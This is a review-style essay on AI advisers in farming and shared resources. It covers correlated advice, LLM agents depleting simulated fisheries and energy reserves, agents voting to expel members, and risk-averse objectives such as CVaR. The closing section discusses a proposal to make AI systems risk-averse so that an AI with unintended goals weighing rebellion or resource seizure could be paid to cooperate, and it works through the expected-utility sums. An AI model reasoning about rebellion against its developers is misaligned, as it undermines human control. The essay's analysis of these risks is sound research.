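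*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that these comparisons depend on how independent models are assumed to behave. Picking at random is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If 70% of mistaken models would choose one wrong answer and 15% would choose each of the other two, two independent models that were both wrong would agree 54% of the time. Much of the 60% agreement could then come from the questions. The cause matters for explaining the agreement, but a region's harvest suffers equally whether advisers fail together because they share training data or because the problem misleads them all in the same way.

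### What farms would have in common

The corn blight of 1970 did not involve AI, but it showed the damage that can result when many companies separately make the same choice. Hazell also found, again in a case without AI, that harvests in different states were becoming more synchronized, for uncertain reasons.

In the Telangana trial, a shared monsoon forecast led pessimistic farmers to plant more land and optimistic farmers to plant less, which probably made their plans more alike.

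In WOFOSTGym, Solow and colleagues simulated one AI agent managing five sunflower fields that had the same weather. The agent applied the same action to all five. One of the three learning methods they tried kept the soil wetter and produced the lowest yield on every field. If five farmers had each picked a method separately, some would probably have avoided that one.

The effects on water supplies and prices are inferences from how those systems work. Suppose a canal can serve 30 farms a day, and each of 100 farms needs water once every five days, so average demand is 20 farms a day. If an adviser picks the same hot day for all of them, 70 farms get no water that day. Each farm's plan was reasonable if water was available, and a reward with a fixed water price assumes that it is.

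Prices can swing for a similar reason, in what economists call a cobweb cycle. Farmers plant according to recent prices, and their combined planting changes the next price. Suppose every 1% of extra corn area lowers the price by 2%, and an adviser changes its users' corn area by 0.75% for every 1% change in price. If farms plant 10% too much corn one year, the price falls to 20% below normal. If every farm follows the adviser, total area then falls to 15% below normal, the price rises to 30% above normal, and the following year's area is 22.5% above normal. If only a third of farms follow it and the rest don't react, total area falls to just 5% below normal and the swings die out.

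An adviser could avoid this by predicting the effect of its own advice on the price, but the simulators don't train that ability. In the reward that Tao and colleagues use, corn sells for $0.158 per kilogram no matter how much farmers plant. In AgriManager, prices vary but don't respond to what the agent grows. Assuming that output doesn't affect price is accurate for one farm but becomes less accurate as more farms adopt the same system.

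## Do language-model agents keep shared resources from collapsing?

When farms draw on the same canal or aquifer and each has its own AI agent, every agent can gain by taking a little more water, but they all lose if it runs out. Since 2024, researchers have tested language-model agents in this situation, using simulated resources simple enough to check by hand.

### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known of these simulations. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses its catch, the simulator announces all the catches, and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If less than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses for good. A run lasts 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a shared pasture and for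 factories that pollute a river.

A full lake's maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest it can replace every month, is 50 tons, or 10 tons per agent. If each agent takes 11 tons instead, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tons to 90, then 70, then 30, and the agents catch all the remaining fish in the fourth month. The group catches 195 tons in total, compared with 600 over a year at 10 tons each, so even a selfish agent that plans ahead has reason to preserve the lake.

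Piatti and colleagues wrote the instructions to avoid encouraging either cooperation or greed. They tested 15 models, running each one five times in each version, with all five agents using the same model. GPT-4o kept the resource going for the full year in 53% of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. The other ten models never kept it going for the full year, and most emptied it almost immediately.

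Discussion among the agents reduced overuse by 21%, but cooperation was fragile. When a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after they had three months to reach an agreement, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. They therefore gave each agent a hint, based on the moral question "What if everybody does this?", that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Agents with the hint sustained the resource for significantly longer.

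### What the replications changed

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery test with three runs per model in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. Every model they reused from the original study passed or failed as before. They also tested newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. In the table, the highest possible catch is 120 tons per agent.

| Model | Months survived | Catch per agent | Months survived with hint | Catch per agent with hint |
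| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 29 t | 12 | 89 t |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20 t | 12 | 120 t |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 23 t | 12 | 74 t |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 71 t | 12 | 116 t |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 119 t | 12 | 120 t |

GPT-4o never let the lake collapse in these runs, but without the hint it caught about 40% less than it safely could have, a shortfall that the survival rate doesn't show. The hint raised GPT-4o's catch because it gives the sustainable limit as a number. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, compared several kinds of hint and found that most of the benefit came from the numbers, not the moral principle. Many of the early collapses therefore look more like arithmetic errors than greed. A builder can fix such errors by stating the limit if it is known, but for a real aquifer or fish stock it is usually an uncertain estimate.

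The replications also weakened the original claim that only the largest models succeed. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, kept the resource from collapsing.

Two of the extensions by Curvo and colleagues show how much the setting matters. In one, the agents share a house and must clear away rubbish before it makes the house unlivable. This is mathematically equivalent to the fishery, yet 8 of 11 models lasted the year in every run, compared with 3 of 12 in the fishery. The other extension mixed models in the same group. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent always lasted the year. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three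 did, and with two and three, the lake collapsed in the first month. The GPT-4o-mini agents typically overfished before the first discussion and then agreed to take less, which was too late if there were several of them. A majority of capable agents wasn't always enough, since four GPT-4 Turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

GovSim gives every agent the same rights, but real water users often differ in power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces SovSim, a simulation of unequal power in which one agent has the right to seize everything left in the pool. Earlier simulations with language-model agents left out that kind of power.

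### An energy reserve in good times and bad

GovSim's lake can always supply enough if the agents show restraint. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) instead varies how scarce the resource is. Four agents share a reserve of electricity that holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and starts half full. Each agent has a small battery and 7.25 kWh of spare power by day. It needs 10 kWh at night, 3 of which it can switch off. If nobody switches anything off, the four agents need a total of 11 kWh a night from the reserve. Anything the reserve can't supply comes from the grid at a high price.

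The reserve renews by the logistic rule, a standard model of fish populations:

renewal = r × S × (1 − S ÷ K)

Here S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity and r is the renewal rate. Renewal is zero when the reserve is empty or full. It peaks when the reserve is half full, at r × K ÷ 4, which is the maximum sustainable yield. If a manager takes exactly that amount every round and one bad round pushes the reserve below half, renewal is smaller than the harvest, and the reserve keeps shrinking until the manager takes less.

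Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only r to set demand at 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 times peak renewal. They ran each of three models ten times in each condition, with 24 rounds per run. Their main measure is the "reserve gap", the average shortfall below the half-full level as a fraction of that level. Rounds at or above the level count as zero.

| | Demand 0.8 × peak | Demand 1.0 × peak | Demand 1.1 × peak | Demand 1.2 × peak |
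| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak renewal per round | 13.75 kWh | 11.00 kWh | 10.00 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
| Reserve gap, GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Reserve gap, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Reserve gap, Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when renewal could cover demand but overdrew it when renewal couldn't. In the scarcest condition, the models emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs. Between 93% and 99% of the expensive grid power was used in the second half of the run. Heavy use of the reserve also reduced its capacity by 5 to 7 kWh.

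The agents could have prevented this with a small cut in demand. In the scarcest condition, demand exceeded peak renewal by 1.83 kWh a night. Not counting wear on the reserve, the agents could have closed that gap if each had switched off about 0.46 kWh, or 15% of its flexible demand. But the damage is hard to notice at first, because every agent gets full service until the reserve runs out. If the group took 11 kWh every night, the reserve would fall from 30 to 28 kWh in the first round and still hold about 20 after five. It would then run out in the tenth, because renewal slows as the reserve shrinks.

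Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues confirmed that the depletion was avoidable by computing what a single planner would do under the same rules. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, the planner never let the reserve close below half. In their calculations, four selfish optimizers also preserved the reserve at 0.95, so selfishness alone didn't make collapse inevitable. At 0.90, the optimizers drained it almost exactly as Grok-4.3 did, with a gap of 0.582. The agents behaved like optimizers that give too little weight to later rounds. Giving later rounds too little weight also makes the risky policy win in the farmland model of Barfuss and colleagues.

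This resemblance could have causes other than discounting the future. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list limited planning, a poor grasp of renewal and failure to coordinate. The design made all three likely, because the agents couldn't communicate and each decision used only the current readings, with no record of earlier rounds. An agent could see that the reserve held 20 kWh but not that it had held 30 five rounds before. The optimizers in the benchmark also counted a kilowatt-hour from the grid as twice as bad as one switched off, while the agents were told only that grid power was expensive. A controller with a memory and the exact penalties might do much better.

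More reasoning helped one of the three models. In the scarcest condition, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102 with a high-effort setting. GPT's gap rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's stayed at about 0.58, but neither change is distinguishable from chance. The gaps were even larger, at 0.63 to 0.72, when the reserve renewed quickly but demand was still 1.2 times the peak, so slow renewal wasn't the cause of the depletion.

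Each agent was told to protect its own supply and warned that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower future capacity for everyone, but none was asked to conserve it. Asking them to might have changed the results. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, arguing that models that protect living things in obvious dilemmas may still destroy them when given a quota or told to treat one metric as the sole objective.

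### Agents that write their own rules

People who share a fishery or a pasture often prevent collapse by agreeing on rules and enforcing them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let agents do the same in a version of GovSim where the lake's capacity can shrink. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent that catches less must draw on its savings, and it drops out permanently if they run out. After each harvest, the agents can propose laws, written as short computer programs. The simulator tests each proposal, the agents vote, and the laws that pass run automatically in every later round. Laws can cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member.

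Rehm tested eight models, two from each of four developers: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, the Flash and 122B versions of Qwen 3.5, and Mistral's Small 4 and Large 3. Each model had five runs per condition, for a total of 40 runs per condition. A run counts as a success if it lasts 12 rounds without anyone starving, even if the agents expelled someone.

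| Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch at the end (need: 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, although the improvement is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. They made little or no difference when fish were scarce. The middle row is the most relevant to a farm that must prepare for dry years. There, the early surplus exactly covers the later shortage if the agents save it. Only 2 runs in 40 succeeded, with or without laws. With no margin, one early mistake could make a run fail, but agents that can't build a buffer in good years would manage stored water or feed poorly.

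In the harshest condition, Rehm started some groups with a shared treasury of 100 units, which raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. At the lake's final capacity, the group is 7 units short each round, so the treasury could cover 14 such rounds, longer than the whole run. Even so, 29 of the 40 groups failed. To succeed, groups still had to limit their fishing and pass a law to share out the treasury.

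Extended reasoning also raised the success rate to 27.5%, but all 11 successful groups succeeded by reducing their membership. With a treasury, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five agents. Without extended reasoning or a treasury, 17% of proposed laws had a preview that named an agent to be expelled, but only 1.6% of those laws passed.

How the simulator presented a law had a large effect on the vote. Rehm replayed one expulsion law to all eight models with a single number changed. The law received 8% of votes when it took effect at once and the preview named the agent it would remove, but 55% when it would remove an agent only in a future crisis. A group of water users might also find it easier to agree on cuts before a drought than during one. Expelling agents early may also have worked better in the simulation. All 7 groups that first expelled someone in the opening three rounds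 succeeded, but only 1 of 6 that waited until round six or later did. This comparison is weak evidence about timing, because groups that were doing well may have had more time to legislate.

### One agent with two goals

An agent can also mismanage a resource it doesn't share. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) put one agent in charge of four simple tasks lasting 100 steps each. They tested two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times on each task. At every step they gave the model its full history, including separate scores for each goal.

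In the sustainability task, the model harvests a stock that can grow to 20 units and regrows faster when more is left. It could take 5 units a step indefinitely from a full stock. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed regrowth. GPT-4o mini tended to let the stock fill up and then harvest too little. In one run, it cycled through catches of 2, 3 and 4 while the stock stayed at its maximum, giving up about 40% of the available harvest.

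In the homeostasis tasks, the model has to keep a quantity close to a target of 100 while random changes raise and lower it. Too much is as bad as too little. Both models usually managed this with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they sometimes did well for dozens of steps and then began increasing one of them without limit. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini raised its additions by 5 units at a time, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 a step. The quantity ended almost 11,000 above its target. At step 99 the model earned 325 points for what it added and lost about 110,000 for being above the target, and it was shown both numbers in its feedback.

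The last task has two goals with diminishing returns, so splitting effort between them earns the most. The model can add up to 10 units per step across both goals, and it loses points when their totals diverge. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units for several steps, then put all 10 into the first goal from step 11 onward. Even before the penalty for imbalance, it earned about 25% less than it would have with an even final balance. By the last step, it was gaining about 0.9 points for its 10 units and losing 460 for the imbalance. Telling the models that balance was necessary reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them.

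In the abstract of the latest version of *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose's main hypothesis is that the models increasingly copied the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. They add that nobody yet knows why the failure appears only in tasks with several goals. A farm manager always has several goals, such as yield, soil and water. But they chose the published examples to illustrate failures, and they don't report how often each kind occurred. Some runs had no failure. Both models are also old and small by 2026 standards. *BioBlue* is therefore good evidence that such drift can happen after a long stretch of good behavior, but weak evidence about how common it is in newer models. The proposed remedy, training models on objectives with diminishing returns, remains a hypothesis.

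### A year of running a business

Newer and stronger models are tested more often in simulated businesses, where the resource that can run out is cash. *Vending-Bench* (2025) has an agent run a simulated vending machine and reports each model's average result and its worst of five runs. Even the top models at the time had runs in which they sold nothing.

Average results have since become much better. *CEO-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average over five year-long runs of the successor test, Vending-Bench 2. In CEO-Bench, the agent runs a company that starts with $1 million. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as the agent paid for customers, product development and capacity, then grew to $12.6 million. An objective that penalized every fall in cash would have discouraged that investment. Results from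 the best run do not show how poorly the agent can perform.

Other recent tests measure the spread of results directly. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) ran each of 18 models through five simulated years and reported a standard deviation with every average. The average includes bankrupt runs, so a model can't improve its score by going bankrupt. *AhaBench* (2026) has agents run a vending business through refunds, phishing messages, machine faults and late deliveries. It reports how many runs avoid bankruptcy and the maximum drawdown, the largest fall in profit from an earlier peak.

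Five runs are too few to measure how often rare failures happen. If a model has a 10% chance of going bankrupt in any year, there is a 59% chance that five runs contain no bankruptcy. Running a business is also a lenient test of how an agent manages a renewable resource, because the agent can order more drinks when it runs out. In GovSim, a lake with fewer than 5 tons of fish never recovers.

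## Which objectives give weight to the worst outcomes?

Better tests would show how often an agent empties a reserve or goes bankrupt, but an agent trained on average results still has no reason to choose a safer plan with a lower average. Its objective has to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Planners have several established ways to do this, which lead to very different plans for the manager who has 100 hectares and needs 350 tonnes a year.

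If the manager plants h hectares of crop A and the rest with crop B, four harvests are possible:

| What happens | Probability | Harvest in tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both crops do well | 81% | 800 + 2h |
| Only A fails | 9% | 800 − 8h |
| Only B fails | 9% | 300 + 7h |
| Both fail | 1% | 300 − 3h |

The mean is 750 + 1.5h.

### Limiting the chance of a shortfall

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a "safety-first" rule, which is to choose the plan with the lowest probability of falling below a required level. With H for the harvest and L for the required level, the rule is

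minimize P(H < L)

Here L is 350. Any plan with 8 to 56 hectares of A has a 1% chance of a shortfall, because the harvest falls below 350 only if both crops fail. Roy's rule ranks all these plans equally, although their mean harvests differ by up to 72 tonnes.

Cerulli and Caracciolo (2025), in *Risk-Adjusted Policy Learning and the Social Cost of Uncertainty*, show that if outcomes follow a normal distribution, the plan least likely to fall below L is the one with the highest (mean − L) ÷ standard deviation. For the two crops, maximizing this ratio gives 26 hectares of A and an implied 0.06% chance of a shortfall. The real chance is about sixteen times higher, because crops that either do well or fail don't follow a normal distribution.

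A chance constraint brings the mean back in:

maximize the mean, subject to P(H < L) ≤ ε

With ε at 1%, the best plan is 56.25 hectares of A. If only A fails, the remaining 43.75 hectares of B yield exactly the 350 tonnes the herd needs. The plan has no margin because the optimizer keeps adding A until it reaches the limit. If B's good yield is 7.9 tonnes per hectare instead of 8, the harvest in those years is 346 tonnes and the chance of a shortfall rises from 1% to 10%. Planting 50 hectares of A would lower the mean by only 9 tonnes, and the herd would still have enough in those years if B's good yield fell to 7 tonnes per hectare.

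A chance constraint can also be impossible to meet. Both crops fail in 1% of years whatever the manager plants, so no plan satisfies a limit of 0.5%. If the crops' failures have a correlation of 0.05, both fail in 1.45% of years, and no plan satisfies the 1% limit either. A builder has to decide in advance what the system should do when no plan meets the limit.

The constraint also treats a shortfall of one tonne the same as a shortfall of 300. The manager could instead put a price on missing grain and maximize the mean minus c times the average shortfall, where c is the cost of a missing tonne divided by the value of an extra tonne. The best plan is again 56.25 hectares of A for any c between 2 and 50. Many managers would find it easier to estimate the price of emergency feed than to choose an acceptable probability of running out.

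### Averaging the worst years

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome across a stated worst fraction of cases, written α. Its standard formula is

CVaR = the highest value, over all b, of b − (1 ÷ α) × E[max(b − H, 0)]

where E means the average over all outcomes. The best b is the harvest at the edge of the tail, and the second term subtracts the average distance below it. For example, with a third of the land in A, the harvest is 533 tonnes if either crop fails alone and 200 if both do. Setting α to 10% and b to 533, the average shortfall below b is 1% of 333 tonnes, or 3.3 tonnes. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting gives a CVaR of 500 tonnes.

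Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* introduced a method that finds where the tail of worst losses begins and reduces the average loss within it, all in one calculation. Their *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) adds that planners can do this with linear programming, a fast standard technique that makes many very large problems practical to solve.

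Planting a third of the land with A gives the highest CVaR for the worst 10% of years. If A covers less than a third, B fails in most of those years, and each extra hectare of A raises their average by 6 tonnes. If A covers more, A fails in most of them, and each extra hectare lowers the average by 7.5 tonnes. The plan is also fairly insensitive to errors in A's odds. If A really fails one year in five, planting a third of the land with A is still best, and the CVaR drops only from 500 to 467 tonnes.

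But this plan gives up 100 tonnes of mean yield to raise the average of the worst years far above the 350 tonnes the herd needs. A common compromise is to maximize the mean plus a weight times CVaR, but this fails badly for the two crops. The best plan is 100 hectares of A if the weight is below 0.2 and 33 hectares if it is above. A builder who adjusts the weight to get something like an even split will never find it, because the mean and CVaR both change linearly between those two plans. With more crops and more kinds of bad year, the best plan would usually change in smaller jumps.

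Using CVaR as a constraint works better. If the manager maximizes the mean but requires the worst tenth of years to average at least 350 tonnes, the best plan is 53 hectares of A. Its mean is only 4 tonnes lower than under the 1% chance constraint, and it yields 373 tonnes when A fails alone, which leaves some margin. This constraint also caps the chance of a shortfall at 10% (here it is actually 1%), because the harvest at the edge of the tail can't be lower than the average beyond it.

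### Planning for the worst case

Maximin ignores probabilities and chooses the plan with the best worst outcome:

maximize the lowest possible H

The lowest harvest, when both crops fail, is 300 − 3h. It is highest when no A is planted, so maximin leads to a monoculture of B, which misses 350 tonnes one year in ten. The result would be the same even if both crops failed together only once in a million years. Maximin makes more sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities and only one plan's worst outcome is survivable. If the manager could buy at most 50 tonnes of feed, B's worst harvest of 300 tonnes would be enough.

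Distributionally robust optimization is less extreme. The planner lists all the probability distributions that seem plausible, called the ambiguity set, and chooses the plan with the highest mean under the least favorable one:

maximize the lowest E(H) across the ambiguity set

The result depends heavily on what the set contains. Suppose the manager estimates from records that each crop fails in 10% of years but can't rule out a rate of 30%.

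| Failure rates in the ambiguity set | Best area of A | Mean under the least favorable rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% for both crops | 100 ha | 900 t |
| Up to 30% for either crop, but not both | 33 ha | 733 t |
| Up to 30% for both crops at once | 100 ha | 700 t |

A more pessimistic ambiguity set doesn't necessarily produce a safer plan. The manager diversifies when allowing for one bad surprise but plants only A when allowing for two, because A still has the higher mean if both crops fail 30% of the time.

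*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for CVaR, where α is the fraction of outcomes that count as the worst. CVaR is the lowest mean that can result from multiplying each outcome's probability by anything up to 1 ÷ α, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. A planner who maximizes CVaR for the worst 10% is therefore prepared for any outcome to be up to ten times as likely as the model predicts. However, a hazard that the model leaves out has a probability of zero, so multiplying it gives it no extra weight.

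### The plans side by side

The table compares these objectives with maximizing the mean and with logarithmic utility, for a manager who has no reserves.

| Objective | Hectares of A | Mean | Average of worst 10% | Chance of missing 350 t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest mean | 100 | 900 t | 0 t | 10% |
| Log utility | 62 | 843 t | 287 t | 10% |
| Highest mean with a 1% chance constraint | 56 | 834 t | 328 t | 1% |
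| Highest mean with a worst-10% average of at least 350 t | 53 | 830 t | 350 t | 1% |
| Highest CVaR for the worst 10% | 33 | 800 t | 500 t | 1% |
| Safety first, using the normal formula | 26 | 788 t | 453 t | 1% |
| Maximin | 0 | 750 t | 300 t | 10% |

The least cautious and most cautious objectives each lead to a monoculture that misses the herd's 350-tonne target one year in ten. The log utility plan misses it just as often. Log utility gives large losses more weight, so the harvest is usually only 44 tonnes short in those years, but it doesn't account for the herd's needs. The objectives that include the target reduce the chance of a shortfall to 1%. CVaR gives the same chance without including the target, but this is partly luck, since its plan would miss a 550-tonne target in 19% of years.

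### Training an agent to avoid bad outcomes

The two-crop problem takes only a few lines of algebra to solve because its table lists every outcome. But a reinforcement-learning agent has to discover bad outcomes by experience. In the usual approach, policy gradient, it learns from batches of simulated episodes. The standard version for maximizing CVaR learns only from the worst episodes in each batch.

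*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes two problems with optimizing only the worst outcomes. The first is that it leaves most of the data unused. In a batch of 400 episodes, an agent that optimizes the worst 5% learns from 20, and one that optimizes the worst 1% learns from 4. Real records are even more limited. A thirty-year weather record has only three years in its worst tenth, and there is a 74% chance that it contains no year in which both of the manager's crops would have failed.

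The second problem is "blindness to success", illustrated by a maze with a short path and a long one. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses one point, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. The short path has the higher mean score overall, but the long path has the higher mean over the worst 5% of episodes (CVaR).

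The agent trained with the standard CVaR method never learned to take the long path. During training, it took that path in up to half the episodes of a batch, but those episodes went fairly well, so none was among the worst 5% it learned from. In most batches, the agent spent all of the worst episodes wandering until it had lost 32 points. Since these episodes were equally bad, the agent couldn't learn from them which actions were better. The same could happen to an irrigation agent if the crop died in every one of its worst seasons.

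Greenberg and colleagues fixed this with two changes. The agent learns from all episodes at first, so it sees successful ones, and training gradually narrows to the worst. The simulator also generates difficult conditions more often than they really occur, and the calculation corrects for the difference. In the maze, neither change was enough by itself, but an agent trained with both took the long path.

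Another test involved assigning servers to handle user requests, with rare surges in demand. The agent trained on the mean ran 4 servers by default and coped poorly with surges. The standard CVaR agent ran 8 all the time. The improved CVaR agent ran 5 and added more during a surge, which gave it a better CVaR than the standard one with a smaller sacrifice in the mean. In a driving test, the standard CVaR method did worse than ordinary training even on CVaR itself, while the improved method cut the average loss in the worst 1% of drives by 28%. Changing the objective is therefore not enough if the training method can't find a plan that does well on it.

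Crop simulators suit this approach because researchers can easily generate the droughts that Tao and colleagues' agents never encountered in training. But a simulator can generate only the kinds of hazards that its builders included.

Researchers have begun to train language models in similar ways. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports better average scores on the most difficult prompts than ordinary training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model whose caution users can adjust without retraining. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), models learned to choose according to a specified utility function, and they generally matched it more accurately when trained on pairs of better and worse answers than on correct answers alone. The first two papers concern harmful or low-scoring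 text, so they are only indirect evidence about how a model would manage a farm.

### Changing plans after a bad year

An agent using CVaR can also make different decisions depending on when it calculates the measure. Suppose an agent scores two-year plans by the average of the worst 10% of two-year totals, and plants only A in the first year. A fails 10% of the time, and those cases make up the whole worst tenth. The score is the ordinary average of those cases, so after a failure the agent does best by maximizing the mean, which means planting only A again. But an agent that applied the same 10% CVaR to the second harvest alone would plant 33 hectares of A. The first agent therefore takes its biggest risk just after a failed harvest, when the manager is least able to withstand another.

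An agent can stick to its original plan if it tracks its running total of rewards. Ni and Lai do this by including in the agent's information at each step how far its rewards have brought it toward a chosen target. This makes its decisions consistent, but the agent still gambles after a failure. Applying CVaR again at every step keeps the agent cautious after a failure, but the caution compounds, since the worst tenth of the worst tenth is only 1% of cases. For a herd that needs 350 tonnes every year, a better objective scores each year separately and counts the grain in the barn.

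### Mistakes that matter more in the tail

Mistakes about bad outcomes affect a cautious agent much more than one that maximizes the mean. Under CVaR, an error in the reward for a tail outcome can count for up to 1 ÷ α times as much as it would under the mean, which is ten times for the worst 10% and a hundred times for the worst 1%. Ni and Lai study agents that learn their rewards from human comparisons, some of which an attacker has reversed. In their guarantee on total losses, moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% multiplies the term for reversed comparisons by ten, but the main term for ordinary learning by only about three. A farm that optimizes for its worst years therefore needs especially good measurements of those years.

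The probabilities may also be wrong. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, object that planning for the worst distribution in a set of plausible ones is inflexible, especially if that distribution is unlikely. They assign a probability to each possible model of the world and apply CVaR across the models, so the agent maximizes its average return under the least favorable share of them. They prove that this pessimism is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so quadrupling the data halves it.

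For example, suppose the manager knows B's odds but has only ten years of records for A, with one failure. The most pessimistic tenth of plausible failure rates for A averages roughly 27%. B has the higher mean when A's failure rate is above 25%, so the manager plants only B. With forty years of records and four failures, the average falls to about 18% and the manager plants only A. This approach protects the manager from being wrong about the odds, but it doesn't protect the herd from a bad year whose odds are well known, because with enough data the manager just maximizes the mean. A manager who wants both kinds of protection has to include both in the objective.

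### What caution costs

In the two-crop example, the 1% chance constraint lowers the mean by 7%, maximizing CVaR lowers it by 11%, and maximin lowers it by 17%. In the forest model of Newman and colleagues, a risk-averse layout lowered the mean by as little as 0.4%. The size of the reduction depends on how many other plans are nearly as good as the best one and how many independent risks the plan covers.

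*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) studies the second factor. Its method lets the planner choose how many uncertain quantities might take their worst values at once, much like the ambiguity set in which only one crop has bad odds. In one example, the planner selects the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit, but each item's weight could be off by up to 10%. Guaranteeing that the load stays within the limit reduced its value by about 5.5%. Accepting a chance of up to 0.57% that it exceeds the limit reduced its value by only about 1.5%. Full protection sacrifices more value because it prepares for every item to be as heavy as possible at once, which almost never happens if the errors are independent. Protecting against a drought that hits 200 fields together would require a larger sacrifice than the 1.5% in this example.

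Cerulli and Caracciolo tried to measure how much is lost by being cautious in European farm policy. They used 31,866 yearly records from 9,336 Italian arable farms between 2010 and 2022, and grouped EU direct payments into low, medium and high amounts per hectare. They then estimated the best payment level for each farm under three rules. The first rule chose the level with the highest predicted farm output. The second, more cautious rule chose the highest ratio of predicted output to its standard deviation, and the third, more cautious still, chose the highest ratio of predicted output to its variance. The reported value of the best allocation was 13.63 under the first rule, 11.16 under the second and 11.12 under the third, which suggests that caution lowers the value by about 18%.

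That figure isn't reliable. The study reports a value of 11.68 for the payments that farms actually received, but average farm output in the same data is 1.54 (in thousands of euros per hectare). The farms' average machine power is 11.68 kilowatts per hectare, so the calculation may have used the wrong variable. The reported value of the actual payments also falls to 7.80 and 6.34 under the cautious rules, although the payments haven't changed. Simple averages of output would have stayed the same.

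The cautious rule also sets the required level at zero. Every record in the data shows output above zero, so the rule protects against an outcome that none of the farms experienced. Two options from the study's simulation show how much the level matters. The first has a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 65, and the second has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. With a required level of zero, the second option is safer, with a 0.1% chance of falling short compared with 12% for the first. If people need at least 25, the first is safer, with a 22% chance of falling short compared with 31% for the second. A planner who ranked the options by the ratio of mean to standard deviation, without first subtracting 25 from the mean, would choose the second option, which has a 60% lower mean and a higher chance of falling short.

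### Caution about the AI's own resources

All these objectives concern the farm's harvest. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes making AI systems cautious about resources of their own, as a second line of defense in case an AI turns out to have goals that its developers didn't intend. Such an AI might try to seize control of a vast quantity of resources. If it were risk-averse, developers could pay it a small, reliable amount to cooperate instead.

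The proposal recommends constant absolute risk aversion, with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−a × w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and a, its risk aversion, is for example 0.01. Utility can never exceed 1, however rich the AI becomes. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning unlimited resources, and that there is a 51% chance of its developers keeping a promise to pay it. Rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5, and cooperating has 0.51 × u(payment). Cooperating is better once the payment exceeds about $394, or around 10 cents a day. An AI that maximized its expected resources would want more than 98% of whatever the rebellion could win.

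Too much risk aversion would cause a different problem, because an AI with a risk-aversion parameter of a = 0.1 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394.

Under constant absolute risk aversion, the AI's choices don't depend on how much it already has. Forethought counts this as an advantage, because trainers can tell which choice to reward without knowing the AI's wealth. It would be a defect in managing a harvest, because a manager with a full barn can take more risk.

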